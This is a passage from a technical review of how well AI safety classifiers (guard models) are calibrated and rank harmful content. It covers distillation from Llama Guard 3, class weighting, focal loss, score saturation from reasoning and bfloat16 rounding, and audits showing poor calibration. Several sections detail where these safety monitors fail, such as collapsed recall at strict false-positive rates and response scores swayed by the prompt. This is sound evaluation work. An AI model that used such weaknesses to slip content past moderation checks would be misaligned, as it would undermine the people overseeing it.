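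Adding the same amount to every logit preserves their order, so the weight leaves the best student's AUROC unchanged. The student is no longer calibrated, however, because a score of 0.5 now corresponds to a risk of 1 / (1 + w), or 7.7% for w = 12. Including each harmful example 12 times in the training set would have the same effect. A developer who knows w can reverse the shift after training, as a later section explains.

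The order of prompts can change when a classifier has a separate weight for each category of harm. Suppose the weight is 8.6 for self-harm and 3 for fraud. A prompt with a 10% risk of self-harm scores 0.49, and a prompt with a 20% risk of fraud scores 0.43. The ranking within each category is still correct, but an application that uses the highest category score as the overall score would rank the less risky prompt first.

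### A recipe for students that run on ordinary processors

In August 2026, da Cruz Filho and colleagues published a recipe that uses both hard labels and class weights. The teacher, Llama Guard 3, labeled each of the roughly 97,000 prompts safe or unsafe, with codes for the kinds of harm involved. The students learned to reproduce these labels in seven categories. Training did not use the teacher's probabilities.

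Each category's weight on positive examples was the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, capped at 12. Self-harm was the scarcest category, with roughly 1,300 positive examples among 97,000 prompts, which gives a weight of about 8.6. With that weight, a self-harm score of 0.5 would correspond to a risk of about 10%, even for a student that learned perfectly. A category with positive examples in a tenth of the prompts would have a weight of 3, and the same score would correspond to a risk of 25%.

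The researchers tested the students on 6,361 prompts whose labels came from existing benchmarks, not from the teacher. They point out that testing against the teacher's labels would have measured agreement with the teacher rather than correctness. They had to map each benchmark's categories onto their own seven, and they did not check the mapped labels against human judgement.

They counted a prompt as blocked if any category scored above 0.5, and got the following results for the teacher and two of its students. The first student is based on DistilBERT, a compact model that processes text but does not generate it. The second is the half-billion-parameter language model discussed earlier, a version of Qwen2.5.

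| Model | Parameters | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% |

The Qwen2.5 student raised 23 false alarms on 600 harmless prompts and its teacher raised 29, a difference that chance could explain. The student also caught fewer harmful prompts than the teacher. The DistilBERT student caught more harmful prompts than the teacher but raised about twice as many false alarms. All three models could have about the same ranking quality but different effective thresholds.

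Da Cruz Filho and colleagues do not measure calibration, and they report no ECE, Brier score, AUROC or AUPRC. Every result uses a threshold of 0.5. They had software for tuning the threshold by category but did not use it because their development set contained no harmless prompts, so tuning would have lowered the thresholds without any penalty for false alarms.

One of their main findings is hard to interpret because they don't report a ranking measure. They retrained the neural student that needs the least compute, a network with about 4 million parameters, without the class weights. Its recall fell from 48.7% to 26.0%, and its macro-F1 on the main benchmark fell from 0.422 to 0.251. Macro-F1 is the average over the seven categories of F1, which combines precision and recall. They conclude that the weighting is the only decisive ingredient of the recipe.

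But the false positive rate fell too, from 16.7% to 9.0%. Recall and the false positive rate both dropped by nearly half, as they would if the researchers had raised the threshold. By the formula above, removing the weights has the same effect as raising the threshold for the best possible student. A lower threshold might therefore have restored much of the lost recall without weights. Giving rare examples more weight may also help a real network with limited capacity learn a better ranking, and an AUROC for each version would have shown whether it did here. The comparison also uses only one training run of each version.

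A student can also closely reproduce its teacher's labeling patterns. Among 25,997 harmful labels in the part of the corpus cleared for commercial use, the teacher assigned more than one category only 13 times. The Qwen2.5 student never assigned more than one anywhere on the benchmark. The students with a separate output for each category assigned more than one in 4.5% to 8.2% of their harmful verdicts, because several of their scores can pass 0.5 at once.

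The researchers also corrected two kinds of mistakes by the teacher before training. It had flagged synthetic personal data too rarely, and it had marked some attack prompts safe even though all of them were harmful by design. Leaving out both corrections changed the overall results by no more than chance could explain.

A third weakness was harmful advice, on which every model in the study had a recall of about 14%. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the category is badly defined, since models from 4 million to 8 billion parameters all fail on it. They may be right, because harmful advice often resembles ordinary advice. But the students all learned from the same teacher, so a weakness in its labels would also have produced the same failure at every size.

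### How a student can rank better than its teacher

A student that only averages its teacher's labels can still do better than the teacher if the teacher's errors are random. Averaging cancels some of the teacher's mistakes on similar prompts when they are in different directions, but not when they are all in the same direction.

A student can also improve by learning from true labels. *HarmAug*, the October 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, also used Llama Guard 3 as the teacher, but its loss combined the teacher's soft labels with the harmfulness labels of an existing dataset, WildGuardMix. Because the dataset contained too few kinds of harm, the researchers then had a language model write 100,000 more harmful instructions. They paired each instruction with a refusal, a harmful answer and an empty answer, and the teacher labeled all three pairs.

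The table gives the AUPRC of the teacher and of the 435-million-parameter student on four benchmarks, with and without the extra instructions.

| Benchmark | Teacher | Student without extra instructions | Student with extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.887 | 0.787 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.482 | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.813 | 0.834 | 0.827 |

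The final student scored higher than its teacher on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix and slightly lower on the other two benchmarks. Its higher overall average is due entirely to ToxicChat. Without that benchmark, the teacher averages 0.867 and the student 0.863.

Neither win shows that distillation itself improves on a teacher. The student had already trained on a separate part of WildGuardMix. The teacher was unusually weak on ToxicChat, where the first version of Llama Guard, an older and slightly smaller model, reached an AUPRC of 0.700. The student also beat the teacher on both benchmarks before seeing the extra instructions, which helped most on OpenAI Moderation and slightly lowered its WildGuardMix result.

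The extra instructions worsen calibration. They have no true labels, so the teacher's thresholded verdict replaces y in the loss. The group of look-alike prompts that the teacher scores 0.7 would then have an average target of (1 − λ) × 0.7 + λ × 1. With λ = 0.5, this is 0.85, which is further from the true rate of 40% than the teacher's score.

### The best ranking with the worst calibration

The loss function can make ranking quality and calibration diverge even more, as in an example from outside safety. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) describes small models trained as gates for an assistant that listens to a conversation. At every pause, the gate decides whether the assistant should offer its user a short hint. The gates learned from yes-or-no labels generated by a language model, which makes them similar to students trained on hard labels. About 12% of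 the 28,058 pauses in the test set called for a hint.

| Gate | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, focal loss and full training | 0.890 | 0.304 | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.888 | 0.091 | 0.049 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.842 | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| RoBERTa-large, partial training | 0.815 | 0.092 | 0.060 |

The gate with the best ranking had by far the worst calibration. Its Brier score was 0.138, worse than the 0.105 that a gate would have scored by always returning 0.12.

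The gate was right about 95% of the time at its chosen threshold, so overconfidence can explain only a small part of its ECE of 0.304. Most of its scores must have been too close to the middle of the range rather than saturated at the extremes.

Focal loss tends to produce such scores. It multiplies the usual loss on a positive example by (1 − q)^γ, and on a negative one by q^γ, so that examples the model already gets right count for less. The score that minimizes the loss for a group is no longer the group's average label. With γ = 2, that score is about 0.31 for a group with 10% positives and 0.69 for a group with 90% positives. Higher risks still get higher scores, so the ranking doesn't change.

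The experiment shows that good ranking did not require such poor calibration. The Llama gate's AUPRC was only 0.002 lower, and its ECE was less than a third as large. The experiment does not prove that the loss caused the poor calibration, because the recipe also updated all of the model's parameters, while training the other gates updated only a small added set.

### Does calibration pass from teacher to student?

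By the argument about averages, a student trained on soft labels should inherit its teacher's calibration, good or bad, to the extent that it can reproduce the teacher's scores. Most experiments testing this use images or network traffic, usually with a hundred or more classes. In those experiments, a soft label contains a probability for each class, whereas a soft label for harm is a single number, so the effects may differ in size for safety classifiers.

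In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) distilled four image classifiers into the same small student. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the students learned only from the teachers' soft labels. Some also trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training images.

| Teacher | Teacher's ECE | Student's ECE without mixup | Student's ECE with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
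| ConvNeXt-Large | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| ResNet152V2 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.050 |

A student trained without a teacher had an ECE of 0.142. Distillation without mixup reduced this to between 0.031 and 0.061, and adding mixup made it slightly worse for one teacher, yet Medina and colleagues call mixup the main cause of the better calibration. With mixup, the distilled students ranked in the same order as their teachers on calibration, and the one underconfident teacher produced an underconfident student.

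The pattern did not hold on ImageNet, a larger and harder set of images. Among the three strongest teachers, the worst-calibrated produced the best-calibrated student. The weakest teacher had an ECE of 0.152, and its student had an ECE of 0.194. The ImageNet comparison with an undistilled student is unreliable. That student's reported ECE is 0.127, but its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.159, and ECE cannot be smaller than that gap.

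Plain distillation did worse in an earlier study, *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (Mishra, Krishna and Mishra, 2023), where the usual heavy weight on the teacher's outputs left the student badly calibrated. Mishra and colleagues reduced that weight and also trained the student on altered images with their true labels. On CIFAR-100, the student then had a lower ECE than its teacher in all six pairs of models they tried. The two studies are compatible because the teachers in the earlier one were poorly calibrated to begin with, and the true labels supplied information that those teachers lacked.

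Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, also concludes that distillation does not necessarily transfer calibration. Huang instead proposes that the small model return a set of probability distributions that contains the larger model's distribution with high probability. The guarantee concerns agreement with the larger model, so it is useful only if that model is well calibrated.

None of these comparisons shows whether a student's calibration comes from information specific to its teacher's labels. Softening hard labels in any way discourages extreme scores, even without a teacher. Label smoothing, for instance, replaces every target of 1 with the same lower value, such as 0.95.

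In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, Abbasi (2026) tested this with students that had no teacher. The task was to identify which of 102 web services had produced a stretch of encrypted internet traffic. Abbasi fixed the hypotheses and the design before computing the main test results. All students had the same architecture, with about 101,000 parameters, and the main teacher combined five networks with 11.3 million parameters in total.

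Abbasi compared the students' negative log-likelihood after rescaling each one's logits by a single number. The distilled student reached 0.601 at the temperature that gave the best accuracy. A student trained directly on the true labels reached 0.609, and one trained with label smoothing reached 0.561. Distillation at T = 4 gave 0.565 but lowered macro-F1 by 1.6 points. A developer could therefore get the same benefit or more from label smoothing, without a teacher. These figures are weak evidence about calibration before any correction, because they were measured after rescaling and because negative log-likelihood also reflects how well a model separates the classes.

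Overconfidence did pass to the student in a separate experiment. Abbasi planted an artificial clue in the teacher's training data. The clue narrowed the 102 services down to about 13 and was always or nearly always right. The students never saw the clue and learned from the teacher's soft labels. Their ECE was 0.0086 higher than that of students whose teacher had learned without a useful clue. The effect is small, but it could have come only from the soft labels.

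Abbasi found that students learned something specific to their own teacher from soft labels at T = 4, but not from hard labels, which give only the teacher's top choice. The test measured whether a student's scores ranked the traffic more like its own teacher's scores than like another teacher's, after subtracting any difference already present in an undistilled student. The effect at T = 4 was clear even when the two teachers differed only in their random starting point. Soft labels at T = 1 had no measurable effect, because a teacher with 96% accuracy gives nearly all its probability to one class.

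*The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple model of that last result. It treats an overconfident teacher's output as a mixture of a well-calibrated probability and a hard label. If the soft part of the loss has a weight of 0.9 and the teacher's output is half hard label, only 0.45 of the total weight is on calibrated probabilities, and the other 0.55 is on hard labels.

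Across 17 image classifiers used as teachers, the teacher's calibration error explained 90% to 92% of the variation in the student's accuracy, depending on the student, while the teacher's accuracy explained only 56% to 68%. Softening the teachers' outputs also raised the accuracy of students trained with the standard loss, by 0.13 to 0.99 percentage points when teacher and student had similar architectures. These results concern the student's accuracy, not its calibration, but they suggest that a student loses much of the benefit of soft labels when its teacher is overconfident.

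A guard model with saturated scores would be such a teacher. If it gave the 1,000 look-alike prompts a score of 0.999 instead of 0.7, the student would learn to output 0.999 from soft labels and 1 from hard labels, even though only 40% of the prompts were harmful.

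## Why do scores pile up near zero and one?

Scores can pile up near zero and one for several reasons. Training can keep enlarging the logits, a guard model can write out reasoning that nearly determines its verdict, and rounding can turn high probabilities into exactly 1. A related problem occurs when a model is asked to state its confidence, because its answers take only a few values. Only some of these causes damage the ranking.

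### Training on data the model can separate

For a harmful text with logit z, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is 0.127 at a logit of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. If a model gives every harmful training text a positive logit and every harmless one a negative logit, doubling all the logits lowers the loss on every text without changing any verdict or the order of the texts. Minimizing the loss therefore always pushes the logits further from zero.

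Conflicting labels limit this growth. If 2% of a group of look-alike prompts carry the label "harmless", the best logit for the group is ln(0.98 / 0.02), or 3.9. Human reviewers often create such conflicts by disagreeing about borderline prompts. A teacher's hard labels contain fewer conflicts because the teacher tends to give similar prompts the same verdict, so a student is more likely to be able to separate its training data perfectly.

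*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that when a linear classifier can separate its training data, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit while the loss falls to zero. The paper also reports an experiment with an image classifier whose loss fell roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of training steps. Since the loss at a large logit z is about e^(−z), this corresponds to a logit that grows like ln t. Ten times as many steps would add about 2.3 to the logit, enough to turn a score of 0.99 into 0.999.

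On new images, the same classifier's loss eventually rose, although its error rate kept falling slowly. Larger logits make each remaining error add more to the loss. A developer who chooses the training checkpoint with the best accuracy may therefore choose one with scores closer to zero or one.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues observed the same tendency in small networks trained on arithmetic. After the networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, most of each update scaled up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any answers.

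Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, can stop this growth, but only once the scores are extreme. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) show in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that with the common Adam family of optimizers, the log-odds of the right answer level off near ln(1/ε), where ε is a small constant in the optimizer. At the usual ε of 10^(−8), this limit is 18.4, which gives a score about 10^(−8) below 1. They trained their networks for up to 10,000 passes over the data, while a guard model may get only one to three, so its log-odds will probably stay far below the limit. But log-odds of 5 already give a score of 0.993.

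### Reasoning before the verdict

Some guard models write out their reasoning before the verdict word. The score is then the probability of "unsafe" given both the text and the reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that a request is harmful, the word "safe" would contradict it, so the score is close to 1 even if the model could easily have reasoned its way to the other verdict. The probability that takes this into account is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

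P(unsafe | text) = Σ P(reasoning | text) × P(unsafe | text, reasoning)

If 70% of the lines of reasoning a model could produce for an input end in "unsafe", the average score over many runs is about 0.7, but any single run gives a score near 0 or 1.

In an October 2025 experiment, Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning lowered a safety classifier's recall at a strict threshold. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, on about 128,000 examples with a label and written reasoning, then tested it on nine sets of prompts and responses, once with reasoning and once with an immediate verdict. Both times, they computed the score from the two verdict words in the usual way.

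| Measure (average over the nine sets) | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 19.8% | 3.7% |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 3% | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 5% | 62.6% | 46.0% |

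At a false positive rate of 1%, both versions would raise about 10,000 false alarms on the hypothetical one million prompts, but the version without reasoning would catch 400 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and the version with reasoning only 138. The accuracy figure doesn't show this difference because it uses a threshold of 0.5, at which the version with reasoning wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless texts.

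When the model reasoned first, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong. Without reasoning, more scores were between 0.3 and 0.7. Chegini and colleagues also cut the reasoning short after each token and read the score at that point. In one example from a version of the model without fine-tuning, a harmless prompt's score rose from 0.09 to 0.99. The average score of all false positives rose similarly, though some of that rise is inevitable because the average includes only texts that the model ended up flagging.

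*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) presents evidence that the verdict of a guard trained to reason is usually fixed before the guard writes any reasoning. When the guard generated new reasoning for the same input several times, the majority verdict differed from the original on only about 5% of inputs. This alone doesn't show that the verdict came first, since every version of the reasoning could have led to the same verdict. But Na also trained a simple classifier on the guard's internal activations at the end of the reasoning and applied it to earlier points. The classifier's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict.

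If new reasoning rarely changes the verdict, averaging over many runs will do little to spread out a guard's scores. Na attributes this stability to training on reasoning written to support the correct label, which teaches a guard to justify a verdict rather than reconsider it. General-purpose models seem to reconsider more. Without fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B flagged 1,095 harmless texts when it gave an immediate verdict, and reasoning corrected 705 of those errors.

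Chegini and colleagues recovered most of both benefits by averaging the scores with and without reasoning. They tested this ensemble only on models they had not fine-tuned. The results below are for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on the nine safety sets.

| Score | Accuracy | Recall at a false positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 80.5% | 36.1% |
| With reasoning | 81.8% | 24.1% |
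| Average of the two | 82.2% | 33.0% |

Across five such models, the ensemble had the best recall at a 1% false positive rate for three and the second best for the other two. Its accuracy was never more than about one percentage point below the better method's. Averaging can help because the two scores are wrong on different texts. A harmless text that scores 0.99 with reasoning and 0.40 without it averages about 0.70, which puts it below a harmful text with scores of 0.97 and 0.85. However, the model still has to write its reasoning for every request.

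### Rounding

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that takes half the memory of float32. A bfloat16 number has only 8 significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighboring values are 1/256 apart, so the largest value below 1 is 255/256, or about 0.9961. Any probability above the midpoint between that value and 1, which is 511/512 or about 0.998, rounds to exactly 1. The logit at that midpoint is ln 511, or about 6.2, so texts with logits of 7 and 15 would both get a score of 1.

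The limit is lower if the software also computes the intermediate steps in bfloat16. The usual formula for a large positive logit z is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Just above 1, neighboring bfloat16 values are 1/128 apart, so adding less than 1/256 to 1 leaves it unchanged. The term e^(−z) falls below 1/256 once the logit passes ln 256, or about 5.5, which is also the figure Barron and colleagues give. The next table shows both limits for three formats.

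| Format | Significant binary digits | Logit above which the finished score rounds to 1 | Logit above which the sum rounds to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| float16 | 11 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| float32 | 24 | 17.3 | 16.6 |

Rounding affects the two ends of the scale differently. Floating-point formats such as bfloat16 keep the same number of significant digits for small numbers, so 0.0001 and 0.0002 stay distinct, but 0.9999 and 0.9998 both round to 1. As a result, the most harmless texts keep separate scores while the most harmful ones are tied, and a strict threshold has to separate texts at the harmful end.

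*Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (Yang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on models that score documents for relevance to a search query. One of them, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, computes its score from two logits, as a guard model does. For one query, five documents scored exactly 1 in bfloat16 and another 19 exactly 0.99609375. When the researchers ran only the last step in float32, the 24 highest scores took 18 different values instead of two.

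The ties made the model's test results unreliable. Yang and colleagues measured how close to the top the first relevant document appeared, on a scale from 0 to 100. The order of tied documents could change the result by 38 points in bfloat16, but by only 1.2 points with the last step in float32. Breaking ties by file order gave 78.5, while a random order would have given 69.4 on average. The researchers suspect the relevant documents tended to come first in the file. A safety benchmark that lists its harmful prompts first could inflate a classifier's results in the same way.

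One line of code fixes this by converting the logits to float32 before computing the score. Converting the score afterwards doesn't help, because a score that has been rounded to 1 stays at 1. Very large logits can still tie in float32. For example, logits of 18 and 20 both give a score of exactly 1. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' argument that ranking on the logits themselves would bring no further benefit because different 16-bit logits always get different float32 scores.

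When a guard's scores are saturated, it is safer to subtract the logit of "safe" from the logit of "unsafe" in float32 and rank by the difference. This gives the same order as exact scores would. Some ties can remain if the model produced the logits in bfloat16, where values between 16 and 32 are 1/8 apart.

### Confidence stated in words

A developer without access to the logits can ask a model to write down its confidence as a number. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested this on a task unrelated to safety in November 2026. A 2-billion-parameter model from Google answered 10,705 questions, mostly about passages of text. It used only 8 distinct confidence values when it stated its confidence along with each answer, and 13 when it judged its answers in a separate step.

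| Source of the score | Distinct values | AUROC | ECE | Answers accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 8 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0% |
| Separate judgment by the same model | 13 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Linear classifier on the model's activations | continuous | 0.88 | 0.22 | 62.1% |

The last column shows how many answers an operator could accept without review if 95% of them had to be correct. Both kinds of stated confidence had a low ECE because their values clustered near 81%, the share of answers that were correct. Stated confidence therefore does not always pile up near 0 and 1. Its main problem is that many answers share each value, so an operator can set a threshold in only a few places. The study used one small model, and a larger one might produce more distinct values.

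The same problem affects safety classification. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Without reasoning, the stated confidence gave an average recall of 10.0% at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 30.6% for the probability of the verdict word. Recall from the stated confidence was zero on five of the nine test sets. Yet the two scores ranked the texts similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. If 2% of harmless texts share the highest stated value, the classifier can't flag anything without exceeding the 1% limit.

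### Ordered scores, ties and confident errors

Three different conditions can produce a histogram with nearly all scores at the two ends. In the invented example below, a classifier gives two harmful texts and one harmless text scores above 0.999. The last column shows the scores after dividing the logits by four, a simple form of the rescaling that a later section covers.

| Condition | Text | Logit | Recorded score | Rescaled score |
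|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Harmful | 12 | 0.999994 | 0.95 |
| | Harmful | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.92 |
| | Harmless | 7 | 0.9991 | 0.85 |
| Tied | Harmful | 12 | 1 | same for all three |
| | Harmful | 10 | 1 | same for all three |
| | Harmless | 7 | 1 | same for all three |
| Confident error | Harmful | 12 | 0.999994 | 0.95 |
| | Harmful | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.92 |
| | Harmless | 13 | 0.999998 | 0.96 |

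If the scores are extreme but ordered, a threshold between the second and third texts separates them without rescaling, though rescaling can make the numbers more realistic. If the scores are tied, any formula applied to them gives all three texts the same result, and the order can be recovered only from saved logits or by running the classifier again. If the classifier is confidently wrong about the harmless text, no increasing function of the score can move that text below the harmful ones. Correcting the order then requires new information, such as a second score or better training.

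Extreme scores alone therefore cannot explain the low recall that Chegini and colleagues found. Classifier B in the earlier example had much more extreme scores than classifier A but ranked the prompts equally well. Reasoning must have moved some harmless texts above harmful ones in the ranking or created ties between them.

Reasoning did not lower recall on every task. On a set of COVID-19 questions, QwQ-32B had to detect answers that a source did not support. Reasoning raised its recall at a 1% false positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. Even at a threshold of 0.5, the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the good answers, so it made few confident errors that could limit recall at the 1% rate.

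A simple calculation can show whether a classifier's scores contain more information than its verdicts. If a classifier returned only yes or no, its AUROC would be

AUROC = ½ × (1 + recall − false positive rate)

On the XSTest responses, the fine-tuned classifier with reasoning had a recall of 97.4% and a false positive rate of 17.9% at a threshold of 0.5. Its verdicts alone would give an AUROC of 0.90, and its actual AUROC was 0.89. On HarmBench, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.72 and 0.71. The scores on these two sets therefore ranked texts no better than the verdicts alone would have. At a false positive rate of 5%, recall was 2.6% on XSTest and 0.4% on HarmBench. On ToxicChat, the verdicts alone would give an AUROC of 0.91, but the actual AUROC was 0.945, so the scores added some information.

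These figures cannot show whether ties or confident errors were responsible. An evaluator could find out by counting the distinct scores and remeasuring recall with float32 logits. If recall recovers, the cause was rounding. Chegini and colleagues plotted QwQ-32B's log-odds and found that reasoning gave both safe and unsafe texts more extreme values, which suggests that confident errors were at least part of the problem.

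### ResponseGuard and the reasoning guard

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, July 2026) compares two guards that can read both text and images. GuardReasoner-VL is a reasoning guard with 3 billion parameters that writes about 238 tokens before its verdict. ResponseGuard has 2 billion parameters and gives its score without writing anything. It turns the request, the response and any image into a list of numbers, and its score depends on how similar this list is to learned reference points for safe and harmful content. This design limits the logit to between −10 and 10, but Na did not test whether the limit improves calibration.

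| Measure | ResponseGuard | Reasoning guard |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on harmful responses | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| F1 on harmful prompts | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| Time per verdict | 0.07 seconds | 10.1 seconds |
| ECE | 4.3% | not reported |
| Scores at 0 or 1 | not reported | 99.8% |
| Share of recall left at a false positive rate of 1% | not reported | about 10% |

The two guards were similarly accurate, and most of the reasoning guard's advantage on prompts came from images. But the reasoning guard's scores were almost all 0 or 1, and at a 1% false positive rate it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

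ResponseGuard's intermediate scores helped identify doubtful cases. When Na set aside the half of cases with the lowest confidence, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. ResponseGuard is also fast enough to check a response after every sentence. With a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95% of harmful responses before they were complete, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones.

The comparison does not show that reasoning caused the saturated scores. The guards learned from the same collection of examples, but they also differ in size, underlying model, training objective and how they compute scores. None of the table's last three rows gives the same measurement for both guards, and ResponseGuard's recall at a 1% false positive rate is unknown.

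Na's earlier study of text guards measured recall for both designs at a false positive rate of 1%. LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter classifier that does not reason, had a recall of 44.8%, compared with 10.1% for a reasoning guard. The two guards also have different architectures. Na points out that rescaling cannot explain the gap in recall.

A strictly increasing function preserves the ranking of texts, but rounding can give different texts the same score. Na ran all the models in the ResponseGuard study in bfloat16, so some of the reasoning guard's 99.8% may be ties that its logits could still break. Ranking the same texts by float32 logits would show how much of the lost recall is recoverable. The experiment by Chegini and colleagues is better evidence about the effect of reasoning, because it tested the same fine-tuned model with and without reasoning.

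## Are the scores of current safety classifiers probabilities?

The scores of most current safety classifiers are not probabilities. Several research groups have measured large gaps between scores and the actual frequency of harm, even in classifiers that rank text very well. The gap depends on the test data, so a classifier whose scores nearly match the frequency of harm on one kind of text can be far off on another.

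### How OpenAI describes its scores

OpenAI has changed its description of its moderation scores more than once. An earlier version of its guide, quoted by a developer in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". When OpenAI released a new moderation model in September 2024, it said in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that the new scores "more accurately represent the probability" that content violates a policy. OpenAI's developer forum post, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, adds that thresholds set for one model should work very similarly on later ones.

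The current guide, in which OpenAI calls the scores the model's confidence, contains neither the warning nor the promise.

OpenAI's published test results for the 2024 model measure how well it ranks content. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists an AUPRC for each of 13 categories, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but no ECE or other measure of calibration.

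The sample output in the forum post is a reason to be cautious about reading the scores as probabilities. For the text "I want to kill them!", OpenAI shows a score of 0.30 for harassment and 0.63 for threatening harassment. The company defines threatening harassment as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, so it cannot be more probable than harassment. Each category's scores could still be calibrated over many texts, but these two scores cannot both be the right probabilities for this text.

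Users also cannot tell what a score means from the yes-or-no flags of OpenAI's moderation service. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reports that the service flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35, and another user points out that OpenAI does not publish its thresholds.

Researchers have not agreed on how to read such scores either. *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper on Meta's first guard model, describes the outputs of OpenAI's service and of Perspective, a similar service for online comments, as probability scores. Liu and colleagues excluded such services from their audit because they did not think the scores could simply be read as probabilities.

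### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

The 2024 audit by Liu and colleagues covered nine open guard models. All nine can judge responses, and six can also judge prompts. The researchers used seven sets of prompts, four sets of responses and one set of jailbreak attacks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The table shows the ECE on every set except the jailbreak attacks.

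| Guard model | Average ECE on prompts | Range over the seven prompt sets | Average ECE on responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.044–0.338 | 0.188 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.076–0.334 | 0.240 |
| Aegis-Guard (permissive) | 0.220 | 0.082–0.594 | 0.194 |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive) | 0.227 | 0.080–0.505 | 0.261 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.122–0.347 | 0.232 |
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.090–0.681 | 0.227 |
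| MD-Judge | – | – | 0.114 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 0.178 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 0.280 |

Every average is above 0.10, the level at which Liu and colleagues consider calibration poor. They identify overconfidence as the main cause. On WildGuardMix prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence.

The ranges depend partly on the datasets. Llama Guard's ECE of 0.681 comes from HarmBench, whose prompts are all harmful. This makes it a class-conditional ECE, which can be high even for a calibrated guard.

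On the jailbreak dataset, the guards were generally worse calibrated on prompts than on responses. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on the prompts but an ECE of 0.349. Most of that calibration error came from underconfidence, although Liu and colleagues treat it as a warning about the guard's reliability. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. At least 0.215 of the 0.349 must therefore come from verdicts that were right more often than the guard's confidence implied. The attacks seem to have made WildGuard underconfident in correct verdicts.

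Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the response. Liu and colleagues grouped the jailbreak responses by the ten chatbots that wrote them. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 0.058 on responses from Qwen and 0.394 on those from Zephyr. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 0.092 to 0.373.

The researchers suspect that guards trained on one model's responses do not generalize well to others. Their results fit this explanation. The three guards they describe as trained on responses from many models had an average ECE of 0.19 to 0.20 across the ten chatbots, while the five trained on responses from a single source averaged 0.25 to 0.32. Some of the variation between chatbots may be noise, because dividing one dataset into ten parts leaves fewer responses in each, and small samples tend to inflate ECE.

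A response score may also partly measure whether the prompt is safe. Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single space, which cannot be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank responses an average 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt, but only 16% after an unsafe one.

Some newer guards have the same weakness. Lek and colleagues paired 250 harmless responses first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The unsafe prompts raised the share of responses called unsafe by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 points for WildGuard. The increase was less than one point for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which have separate instructions for judging prompts and responses.

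### Scoring the text under each label

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues published the most direct comparison of ranking and calibration. They tested 12 existing guards, including several released after the 2024 audit, alongside their own model, LLaDA-Guard.

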